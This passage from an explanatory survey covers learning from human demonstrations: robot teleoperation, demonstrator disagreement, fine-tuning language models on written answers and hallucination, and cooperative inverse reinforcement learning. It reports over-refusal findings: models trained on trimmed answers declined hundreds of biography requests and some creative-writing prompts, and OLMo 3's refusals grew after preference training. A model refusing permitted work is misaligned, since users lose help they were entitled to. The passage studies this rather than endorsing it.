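| Both | 90% | 88% |

Vibration worked better for the circle, where the main problem was speed and people could slow down immediately, while the picture worked better for the peg. In the peg task, vibration alone produced the most feasible movements, but they also varied more from one demonstration to the next, so a robot can apparently learn less from them.

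The training method also ignored movements that the robot could not follow. When the robot learned from only the first half of the demonstrations, removing this filter reduced its success rate from 76% to 32% with the peg and from 64% to 36% with the circle. When it learned from all the demonstrations, removing the filter made little difference, and the robot still succeeded in 88% of trials on both tasks. By the end, the demonstrators had adapted so well that they made few movements the robot could not follow.

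Everyone worked without feedback first, so practice could explain part of the improvement. It probably does not explain most of it, because the first round gave people no information about the robot's speed limit.

The feedback leads people to fit their demonstrations to one particular robot. If a faster robot later learned from the same recordings, it would still trace circles at the old robot's speed. Inverse reinforcement learning might infer that the person wanted to draw the circle slowly, just as it might produce the wrong explanation for Zeus's careful bed-making.

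Some researchers now make this adaptation part of teaching robots. In *HuMI* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots without one present, people watch a live preview of the pose the robot would take and adjust their movements to it.

### When demonstrators disagree

Operators who each give good demonstrations can still teach a robot to fail when their demonstrations are combined. Suppose a robot has to reach a cup behind a vase 12 centimeters wide. Half of the operators move the gripper safely past the vase on the left, 10 centimeters from its center, and the other half move it safely past on the right at the same distance.

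If the robot had only two possible actions, left and right, behavioral cloning could learn that each occurs half the time. But an arm can move by any distance, and a simple network predicts just one number, x, for how far to swing. Engineers usually train it to minimize the average squared error. With −10 for left and 10 for right, this is

½(x + 10)² + ½(x − 10)² = x² + 100

The error is smallest when x is 0, so the network sends the gripper straight into the vase. If seven operators in ten go left, the gripper swings 4 centimeters left and still hits the vase, but if nine in ten do, it swings 8 centimeters and gets past. A few people with a different style may therefore do no visible harm until more of them join.

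Newer policies can avoid averaging the recorded routes. A diffusion policy starts with a random movement and removes the noise, which produces a movement close to one of those routes. Because it starts from different noise each time, it may go left on one attempt and right on the next. Flow models such as π0.5 work in a similar way. These policies also plan a short series of movements at a time, so they don't have to choose a side again at every step. But near the point where the routes divide, a new plan may still contradict the last one.

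A diffusion policy can represent two possible actions without knowing which is right. The AgiBot team gives the example of two robots whose joint sensors differ by four degrees. For the same picture, one robot's recordings show an angle of 30 degrees and the other's show 34. The policy can produce either angle, but it may pick the wrong one unless it knows which robot it is controlling. With an observation mismatch, it will choose one of the two arms instead of a motion in between, but will still be wrong half the time.

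Before these policies became common, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, tried to make the demonstrators agree. They first trained a group of five networks on one skilled person's demonstrations. When a new person demonstrated the task, they compared each action with the networks' prediction:

compatibility = 1 − min((predicted action − demonstrated action)² / λ, 1)

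If λ is 0.4 and the squared difference is 0.1, the compatibility is 0.75. If the squared difference is 0.4 or more, the compatibility is zero. The formula applies only where the five networks' predictions are similar. Where they differ, the first demonstrator has left a gap in the demonstrations, so the program treats any action as fully compatible. People can therefore show something new as long as it does not contradict what the robot has already learned.

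New demonstrators watched five examples of the robot doing the task in the first demonstrator's style. As they worked, a green or red light showed whether each action was compatible with that style. The program rejected a demonstration if more than 5% of its actions were incompatible. It then showed the person the three worst moments next to a matching example from the first demonstrator.

The clearest result came from a robot arm that slid a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first demonstrator always tilted the pan forward, and a policy trained on 15 of these demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time. Four other people then gave five demonstrations each without guidance. Some tilted the pan sideways, and adding the new demonstrations lowered the success rate to 30% on average. When the same people gave five guided demonstrations, the success rate rose to 85%.

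People always gave the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may have improved the guided ones. In two simulated tasks, the improvement was much smaller. Guided demonstrations raised success from 13% to 16% at putting a nut on a peg and from 25% to 32% at putting a hammer in a drawer. Unguided demonstrations slightly reduced success in both tasks.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested whether a more flexible network would make the guidance unnecessary. A recurrent network, which keeps track of earlier steps, succeeded at the hammer task 43% of the time when trained on the first demonstrator's recordings alone. Adding one incompatible operator's demonstrations raised the rate to 48%, while adding another's reduced it to 9%. A network that could represent two alternative actions did poorly with both operators. Flexible networks can handle some disagreements between demonstrators, but these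 early ones were not reliable.

The method treats the first demonstrator as correct. The researchers point out that if that person pours the cereal before the milk, the program will steer everyone else toward doing the same. This hardly matters when people move a nut, but a household robot might learn one person's habits from recordings that many people made. The apparent agreement would mislead anyone pursuing alignment through imitation, because the program had rejected the people who disagreed.

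Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, worked out when variety helps and when it hurts. They prove a limit on how far the situations that a policy gets into can differ from the demonstrator's:

difference in situations ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × (difference in actions at step t)

H is the number of steps in the task, and the sum runs from step 0 to step H − 1. In a task of 100 steps, a difference at the first step has a weight of 100 and a difference at the last step has a weight of 1. Disagreement over which side of the vase to take is especially harmful because it comes early.

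The policy can match the demonstrators more easily if they always do the same thing in the same situation. Belkhale and colleagues recommend this consistency, but not identical recordings. Variety can also come from the robot's surroundings. For example, someone could nudge the robot during a demonstration, and the operator could bring it back.

A simulation experiment compared two sources of variety in demonstrations. In one set, random disturbances moved the robot and the demonstrating program responded correctly. In the other, the program itself made random errors, which covered about the same range of situations. Disturbances generally improved the learned policy until the demonstrations became too thinly spread. When there were few demonstrations, the program's errors did much more harm, because the learner received them as examples of what to do, whereas disturbances gave it examples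 of correct responses to unusual situations.

The evidence from human demonstrations is weaker. On one simulated task, training on 200 demonstrations from a proficient operator gave a 58% success rate. Training on sets of 100 from groups rated better, okay and worse gave 36%, 12% and 2%, respectively. But the proficient operator also provided more demonstrations, and the worst group took more than twice as many steps. By the researchers' measure, the worst group's actions even varied slightly less, although its members grasped the nut in visibly different places. The researchers measured variation at one moment at a time, which apparently didn't capture differences in overall strategy.

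Since then, other researchers have developed ways to filter recordings automatically. Narayanan and colleagues describe one program that removes the parts of a demonstration that make little progress, and another that ranks demonstrations by their effect on the trained policy. Meanwhile, the builders of large datasets have sought more variety. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, the DROID dataset emphasizes recording at different sites with different operators. Recordings from more sites show a robot how to work in unfamiliar rooms. But with more operators, there are also more differences in how they do the same task, and engineers then have to remove those differences or train a policy that can represent them.

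### What collectors tell operators to do

*The Robot Data Factory* (2026) compares collecting robot data to running an experiment. The comparison fits the instructions that Fortier, Adamson and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft gave their teleoperators for *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox*. They recorded 1,993 demonstrations with a two-armed robot and a box of buttons, sliders, switches, wires and a knob.

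The instructions leave operators little freedom in how they move. Operators should be efficient, keep moving unless they are waiting for something such as a falling wire, and finish most tasks within 20 seconds. They should press buttons with the gripper closed. To flip a switch, they should hold the box by its handle with one gripper and move the switch with the other. Operators who follow these rules will do each task in more similar ways.

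The operators also follow a script for the starting position, which specifies how to set the controls and which way to turn the box before each demonstration. If they chose the positions themselves, they might favor a few without noticing. This is close to what Belkhale and colleagues recommend, since the situations vary while the style stays the same.

Another instruction reduces observation mismatch by having operators keep the relevant part of the box in view of both of the robot's wrist cameras whenever possible. When one gripper turns the knob, operators have to hold the other where its camera has a view of the knob. A person turning a knob would have no reason to hold up the other hand like this.

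The rules also allow for mistakes. If operators push a slider too far, they push it back and keep the recording, whereas Naveen Kumar has to start over if he misses a step in folding a towel. Fortier and colleagues also collected several hundred demonstrations that began in positions where earlier policies had got stuck. These helped most with pulling wires and turning the knob. This is consistent with the results in *I3L*, where Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) used a version of DAgger. Adding 100 recordings with human corrections raised success by 68 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for 100 more ordinary demonstrations.

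Apart from these recovery demonstrations, Fortier and colleagues did not compare their instructions with any others. The policies worked reasonably well on the original box, but random starting positions had not prepared them for a different layout, and they did much worse when the researchers rearranged the box's parts.

The instructions also tell operators to stop recording as soon as they finish the task. This saves time and keeps aimless movements out of the data. But a household robot that learned from such recordings would have no example of what people do after they finish cooking, such as checking that the stove is off.

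## Writing answers for language models to imitate

People also give demonstrations by writing. Chatbot developers usually start with a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large collection of text. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller set of prompts, each paired with a good answer. This is behavioral cloning applied to text, where the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far and the action is the next token.

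The demonstrators here are the people who write the answers. They don't have to deal with stiff robot arms or delayed video, but they can easily write things the model has no way to work out.

### What OpenAI asked its writers to do

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test in which they answered sensitive prompts and researchers graded the answers. The contractors then answered about 13,000 prompts to make a training set. Customers had submitted 1,430 of these prompts, and the contractors wrote the rest. Most answers were short, with a median of 18 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 39 for the customers'.

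OpenAI asked the writers to infer what the user wanted and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The writers also had to consider whether an answer was truthful or might do harm, but helpfulness came first. When contractors later rated the finished models, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues say they really care about. The model therefore learned from people following an order of priorities that OpenAI had assigned but did not itself prefer.

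Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. Further training with rewards based on the raters' preferences improved the answers again. The writers prioritized the user and the truth about the world, not what GPT-3 already knew.

### Browsing with the model's commands

OpenAI had shaped its demonstrators' behavior more directly a few months earlier in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. At each step, the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the text at its current place on a page. It must reply with one command from a short list, such as search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage for later use.

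A base model hasn't been trained to use these commands, so people demonstrated them about 6,000 times. They used a graphical version of the browser, which was easier to work with but displayed essentially the same information and allowed the same actions. People who would normally open several tabs or call a friend could do neither, but everything they did corresponded to a command that the model could copy. As with the AgiBot operators who worked from the robot's cameras, the equipment caused most of the change in how people behaved.

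The interface probably left some mismatch between what the person knew and what the model was given. At each step, the model has no memory of earlier pages beyond the summary, while a person remembers pages they read but did not quote. A person may also know the answer already and search for a page that confirms it. Nothing in the model's input would then explain why the search was so well aimed.

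In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answer over the demonstrator's. That model was trained to imitate the demonstrators, but it also produced 64 answers to each question, and a second model trained on human preferences picked one. Nakano and colleagues point out that imitation alone would not be expected to get past 50%.

### Facts the model does not know

Suppose a writer answering a prompt about where Benedict is located looks it up and correctly writes "Hubbard County". In an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), the base model never gave this answer. Its guesses included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas.

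Fine-tuning raises the probability of "Hubbard County" after this question. Nothing the model learned earlier about Benedict supports that answer, so this can happen in only two ways. The model can memorize this question and answer, which takes many repetitions, or it can learn to answer questions about obscure places by naming a county without hesitation. If it learns the second, it will do the same for other obscure places, and the county will usually be wrong. The writer has acted on information that the learner lacks, like an operator who reaches for a mug outside the camera's view.

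Gekhman and colleagues asked their base model each question 170 times, with varying examples of how to answer, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did little harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and had become worse at recalling what it knew before. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On the facts that the base model had known most reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

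Stopping training early is a simple remedy for overfitting, but developers may have reasons to continue. OpenAI made 16 passes through the InstructGPT demonstrations. The model began to overfit after the first pass, but raters preferred the results of longer training.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the answers in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. They replaced the correct answer to every unknown question with "I don't know".

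| Answer given for unknown facts | Length of training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Best stopping point | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The new answers cut the number of false statements by more than half and made long training almost harmless. But the model also declined some questions that it would otherwise have got right.

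Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model responds to questions it cannot answer. They propose that fine-tuning teaches it a "blind guess", the single distribution of answers that minimizes the total penalty over the unfamiliar training examples. In supervised fine-tuning, that distribution matches how often each answer occurs among those examples.

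One test of this used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The models trained on these two sets both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread and the second's toward half B and half C.

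Kang and colleagues trained language models on three sets of answers to trivia questions. The model trained only on true answers made more false statements as questions became less familiar. The second set answered unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and as questions became less familiar, the resulting model increasingly gave that answer instead. The third set had just as many "I don't know" answers, but in random places, and the resulting model gave that answer equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. So writers need to use "I don't know" specifically for questions that are unfamiliar to the model.

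### A habit of guessing, or forgetting

Later researchers have confirmed the harm but dispute its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training set contained no unknown facts.

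Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, and others had random codes. A million facts about the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about the codes lowered it by at most 4. If the damage came from a habit of answering regardless of knowledge, both kinds of facts should have done similar harm. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

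The evidence for interference is good, but it does not rule out a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions that the model used to answer correctly, while Kang and colleagues looked at questions the model could never answer. Forgetting where Milan is and inventing a location for Benedict may have different causes. The random codes also look so unlike real names that a habit learned from them might not spread.

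If interference is the main problem, engineers can address it without requiring writers to change their answers. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points.

### Staying within what the model knows

A writer who adapted to the model would leave out facts that the model cannot support, or write "I don't know" despite knowing the answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 answers written by volunteers and other contributors to a public dataset.

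A program divided each answer into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that agreed with it and at most two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of the factual claims passed. A language model then rewrote each original answer without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

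Becker and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the original answers and another on the trimmed ones, then asked both for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36% of the first model's claims and 56% of the second's. But the second model refused 252 of the requests, compared with 4 for the first, and made about half as many supported claims (2,561 compared with 5,061). Most of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The second model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions, mostly requests for creative writing, where there was little risk of factual error.

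Another comparison supports the idea that models learn a habit. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same 302 refusals, but the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims in the other answers. The models trained on these sets declined to write 214, 13 and 4 of the biographies, respectively. Refusals apparently teach a model to decline only if the other answers don't show it stating facts it doesn't know. Interference between names would not obviously produce this pattern. A writer who removed only some of the unfamiliar facts might achieve little, because the share of supported claims was 39.5% with the half-known set and 39.1% with the unknown set.

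In these experiments, software adapted the answers after people had written them. We can only infer whether writers could do this themselves, but it seems unlikely. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 answers from a model to judge how reliably it got a single fact right. A writer would have to guess, much like the people who chose a panda to teach a program about polar bears. Writers who kept to facts they were sure the model would get right could also lose some accuracy. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the most useful training facts were ones that the base model sometimes got right, which led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right.

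It is also unclear whether "I don't know" is a faithful demonstration. A writer who has just looked up Benedict would not ordinarily say it, but a person who had never heard of the place might, and the model has no more information than that person. Alignment through imitation can mean copying a person's words or copying how those words depend on what the person knows. Only the second produces a model that says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and writers can demonstrate it only by pretending to know less than they do.

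### Answers that are easier to learn from

Models often learn less from human answers than from those of other models, even when the facts are not in doubt. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned the model Mistral 7B on 1,000 school math problems. Before training, it solved 41.3% of the test problems. Training on solutions written by people raised this to 43.4%, and training on solutions written by GPT-4 raised it to 59.7%. Model-written answers usually led to better results across five kinds of task and two models, though the difference was negligible on some programming tasks.

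GPT-4's tendency to explain more is only part of the reason. Its ordinary solutions to algebra problems averaged 327 tokens and led to 30.2% accuracy. When the researchers asked for more detailed steps, the solutions grew to 452 tokens and accuracy fell to 23.9%.

Ren and colleagues attribute much of the difference to familiarity, which they measure by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log π over the tokens of the answer)

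Here π is the probability that the learner gives to each token. A perplexity of 2 means each token is about as hard for the learner to predict as a coin toss. Human answers had clearly higher perplexity than model-written ones. To separate style from content, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own solutions. Paraphrases for the school problems with an average perplexity of 2.2 led to 60.0% accuracy, and those with 5.6 led to 54.7%. This effect is much smaller than the gap between human and GPT-4 solutions, so familiar style probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

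They also had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style. Only 74% of the rewritten solutions to school problems still had the right answer, but Mistral scored 51.0% after training on only those, compared with 43.4% after training on all the originals. A familiar style didn't help on common-sense questions, where Mistral learned worse from its own correct answers (58.6%) than from human ones (68.0%), because many of its answers were reached through bad reasoning.

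The best teacher also depends on the size of the model being trained. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained models on two sets of solutions to the same 7,500 math problems: short solutions, and solutions from a model that reasons at length, with doubts and second attempts. The table gives average scores on five tests.

| Learner | Short solutions | Long solutions |
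|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

The model with 3 billion parameters scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, which was better than with either kind alone. A small model might have the same trouble with an expert's long proof, but that is an inference, because models wrote all of these solutions.

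In 2026, the strongest model was still not always the best one to imitate. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compares models as demonstrators for agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using successful recordings of the same tasks from each model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks on its own, but agents trained on its recordings did worst. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is likely because a learner that cannot reproduce the demonstrator's style drifts away from the demonstrations, as robots trained by imitation do. The paper therefore selects correct solutions that the learner could plausibly have produced.

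A learner gains little from solutions it would have written anyway, so the easiest solutions are not necessarily the best. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) suggests choosing solutions that depart from the learner's usual patterns but match some of its rarer ones. Gekhman and colleagues found something similar for facts that the model only sometimes recalled.

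### What goes missing when models replace the writers

These results and the cost of human writing both give developers reason to replace human writers. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) notes that human-written reasoning is expensive and that it offers no clear way to teach a model to solve problems the writers can't. According to *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), training on another model's solutions and reinforcement learning have both proven effective for long reasoning. Neither method requires a person to write out the reasoning.

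It is harder to establish how much people still write for the leading models of 2026. Becker and colleagues point out that Alibaba, for example, has not released the data mixture for Qwen 3 Instruct, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its training answers came from people. More is public about OLMo 3, whose developers released the model as it stood after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage, it refused 9 of the 500 biographies. It refused 200 after training on preferences and 229 after reinforcement learning, so most of its tendency to refuse appeared after the imitation stage.

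Recorded computer work is just as hard to quantify. People produced the WebGPT sessions, an early example, and models produced the more recent terminal recordings. Neither shows how many hours of human computer work companies use to train the agents they sell today.

Replacing human answers can make a model's reasoning harder to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, 2025) describes fine-tuning models on four kinds of reasoning. Raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 gave the best performance, but 100 participants rated it the least interpretable. One of the other kinds would have served a person checking the model's work better.

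Replacing people's answers with a model's also weakens the safety argument for imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument applies to copies of people. If the answers come from a model that developers trained for reward, a perfect copy will have whatever behavior that training produced. The substitution is easy to overlook because the answers may still read like a person's.

Ren and colleagues tested a compromise that could keep people involved. Mistral wrote an answer, and GPT-4 corrected its errors with as few changes as possible. After training on these corrected drafts, Mistral scored 56.2% on the school problems and 31.4% on algebra, about as well as after training on GPT-4's own solutions. A human editor could do the same job, much as a demonstrator in DAgger corrects what the robot has already started. The model would get the editor's knowledge in a form it can learn from, but most of the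 sentences would be written by the model rather than a person.

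## When the learner misreads a teaching demonstration

A writer who looks up where a place called Benedict is and then answers "I don't know" is teaching a language model when to decline. A learner that took this answer as ordinary behavior would infer that the writer had never heard of the place. The distinction makes no difference to a model that only copies the words, but a learner that infers what people know or want will reach different conclusions depending on whether it assumes they are doing a task or demonstrating it.

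### Four combinations

The demonstrator can be doing the task or teaching it, and the learner can be literal or teaching-aware. Suppose the goal in the grid with goals X and Y is Y. A person who is only doing the task sometimes errs, and takes the inner path to X 9% of the time. A literal learner that sees this path allows for such errors and still gives Y a probability of about 17%. A teaching-aware learner that expects α to be 10 assumes that a teacher would almost never take a path that suggests the wrong goal so strongly. The odds of 5 to 1 in favor of X become 5¹⁰ to 1, which leaves Y a probability of about one in ten million.

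The table gives the average penalty for each combination after one path. The penalty is the negative log of the probability the learner assigns to the true goal. It is zero for a learner that is certain and right, and 0.69 for one that has learned nothing.

| | Literal learner | Teaching-aware learner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator only doing the task | 0.29 | 1.83 |
| Demonstrator teaching (α = 10) | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

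The literal learner does well with both demonstrators, and better with the teacher, who takes clearer paths. The teaching-aware learner is almost perfect with a teacher, but when the demonstrator is only doing the task, it does worse on average than if it had seen no demonstration.

In this grid, both learners favor the same goal after any path and differ only in how sure they are. This difference matters when the robot has other evidence. Suppose that, before the person moved, the robot had good reason to consider Y a hundred times as likely as X. After the inner path to X, the literal learner still favors Y by 20 to 1, while the teaching-aware learner favors X by almost 100,000 to 1. The harm comes from expecting very careful teaching. If the teaching-aware learner expected α to be 1, its beliefs here would match the literal learner's.

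### Exaggeration that looks like a preference

Suppose a cook washes their hands after handling raw chicken, notices that the learner was looking away, and washes them again. Behavioral cloning copies both washes. A learner that infers goals but takes the demonstration literally, as ordinary cooking rather than teaching, may conclude that the cook cares a great deal about clean hands, and then wash twice even after touching bread.

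A teaching-aware learner has another explanation available. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe a demonstrator who is rewarded for both the task and its effect on the observer:

reward for showing = reward for the task + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the truth)

The number κ is the weight the demonstrator gives to informing the observer. Suppose the second wash loses 2 points for the time it takes but raises the beginner's belief that washing is necessary from 0.5 to 0.9. If κ is 10, that increase is worth 4 points, so the second wash is worthwhile even if it doesn't make anyone's hands cleaner. A learner that includes this term can discount the second wash and wash only once when it cooks alone. But if the cook washed again because the chicken had leaked, the same learner might discount a wash that was done for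 a good reason.

A teaching-aware learner can also give too much weight to something the person did not do. Milli and Dragan illustrate this in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* with a robot that knows it may walk on pavement but not whether it may walk on grass. One route crosses pavement, and an equally good one crosses grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes each route half the time, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

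If the person takes the pavement, a literal learner that started with a one-half probability that grass is allowed lowers it to one third. A teaching-aware learner concludes that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed. If the person was not teaching, the teaching-aware robot may avoid every lawn because someone happened to take the pavement once.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

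Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made teaching part of the learning problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a random situation and a random θ, a number or list of numbers that determines the reward function. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the situation and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward.

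The robot therefore benefits from finding out what the human wants, and the human benefits from helping it do so. Nobody has to program a separate goal of teaching or learning. The robot does not adopt the human's desires as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee, not want coffee for itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this game with two phases. The human demonstrates in the first phase, and the robot acts alone in the second. The robot's best policy is then to maximize the reward for the average θ, given what it has learned. The usual assumption is that the human demonstrates like an expert, who collects as much reward as possible in the first phase and ignores how this affects what the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating this way is not always the human's best response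 to a robot that expects an expert.

The proof uses an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot can infer only that θ is below 0.5, so its average estimate of θ is 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the expert makes one of each instead, they are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that paperclips and staples are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The expert's demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's output is worth 4.1 more.

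The person should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot's responses remain best even when it accounts for how the person is choosing, so neither would do better by changing.

The result depends on what the robot can do. If it could make 100 items of one kind instead of 90, the expert's demonstration would be best for every θ. The theorem therefore shows only that expert performance can be the wrong way to teach.

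Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulation. A program playing the human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the time, and then the robot acted alone from a random position. Rewards depended on how close the robot was to each of 3 or 10 points, some attractive and some to be avoided. The robot always used a literal form of inverse reinforcement learning. The instructive program chose the path with the highest value of

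reward of the path − η × (distance between the path's features and those the robot expects)²

The features record how close the path comes to each point. The expected features are their averages over the paths the robot predicts for someone with the true reward function. The number η sets how much reward the program will give up to match those averages. In one example with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid, while the instructive program visited both areas.

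Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, instructive demonstrations led to better results on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. They worked best when the robot assumed the demonstrator made a moderate number of errors. The robot learned nothing from the path if it assumed the demonstrator moved at random. If it assumed no errors, many reward functions would lead to the same path, so the teacher could not use the path to distinguish them for the robot.

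This is good evidence that a literal learner can benefit from teaching, but the simulated teacher knew the robot's algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach this way too. But in Sumers and colleagues' collecting game, most human teachers simply played for the best score.

### When both sides reason about each other

The best pair of policies in this game assumes that the human never errs and that both players can coordinate before it starts. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced these assumptions with a model of human decisions from psychology. The human usually chooses actions that lead to good results for the team, but sometimes errs:

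P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(action, robot's belief, goal))

Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, and a higher β means fewer errors. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its belief:

new belief in goal ∝ P(action | goal) × old belief in goal

The two formulas depend on each other, because the value of an action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and what the robot should infer depends on which actions the human finds valuable. Fisac and colleagues look for values that satisfy both formulas at once, working backward from the end of the task. The human in their model gets no bonus for informing the robot, so teaching is worthwhile only because a better-informed robot is more helpful.

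In one example, a person wants tomato soup, but the robot expects to make salad, which needs spinach. The person waits for a turn without adding anything. A literal robot still expects to make salad. A teaching-aware robot infers from the same pause that the person doesn't want salad, since they would have added spinach, and switches to soup.

In simulations with four recipes, the human and robot made the right dish 97% of the time when they reasoned about each other, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's inferences and the robot took the human's actions literally. With a very error-prone human, the rates were 29% and 24%, because nearly random actions give a robot little information.

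The model assumes that the human can work out what the robot currently believes. Mirenzi and Admoni studied a case in which teachers could not do this because they did not see one another's lessons. Human and robot may also settle on different conventions. If a person requests a blue or a red object by pressing a blue or a red button, pressing blue to request red works as long as both use that convention. Fisac and colleagues expect people to choose the obvious convention, but many tasks have no obvious one.

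*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) addresses a related problem in which the game is played over many rounds. ("Assistance game" is the later name for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game.) The paper gives efficient algorithms with which the human and the assistant can each learn a nearly optimal policy, but people may not learn the way the human's algorithm does.

Computation was another obstacle. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to solve small cooking games up to about 3,500 times faster. The human knows the goal, so once the program has a plan for the robot, it can calculate the human's best action instead of searching every possible human strategy. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies still used around ten or fewer possible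 settings of the reward function, while its own environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰.

Fisac and colleagues relied on earlier psychological research on how people teach one another and did not test their method on people. Malik and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, ran a pilot with 12 people, ten of them with a technical background. Each participant cooked with two simulated robots, one described as a "student" that expected teaching and the other as an "observer" that would just watch. The human and the robot had two turns each to make the right recipe out of two to five possibilities.

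Averaged over all the tasks, the teaching-aware robot's advantage was not quite significant (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only when there were five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible with either one.

Malik and colleagues call the pilot very preliminary. Each person played only once with each robot at each level of difficulty. The participants also knew which robot would interpret their actions as teaching, so the experiment shows what a teaching-aware robot can do in favorable conditions but not what happens when people don't know the robot is interpreting them this way.

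### The argument for a literal robot

Milli and Dragan asked which assumption is safer if the robot's designer doesn't know how people will behave. They prove that, in any game where human and robot share the same reward, the four combinations always have the same order from best to worst:

1. a teaching human with a teaching-aware robot
2. a teaching human with a literal robot
3. an ordinary human with a literal robot
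4. an ordinary human with a teaching-aware robot

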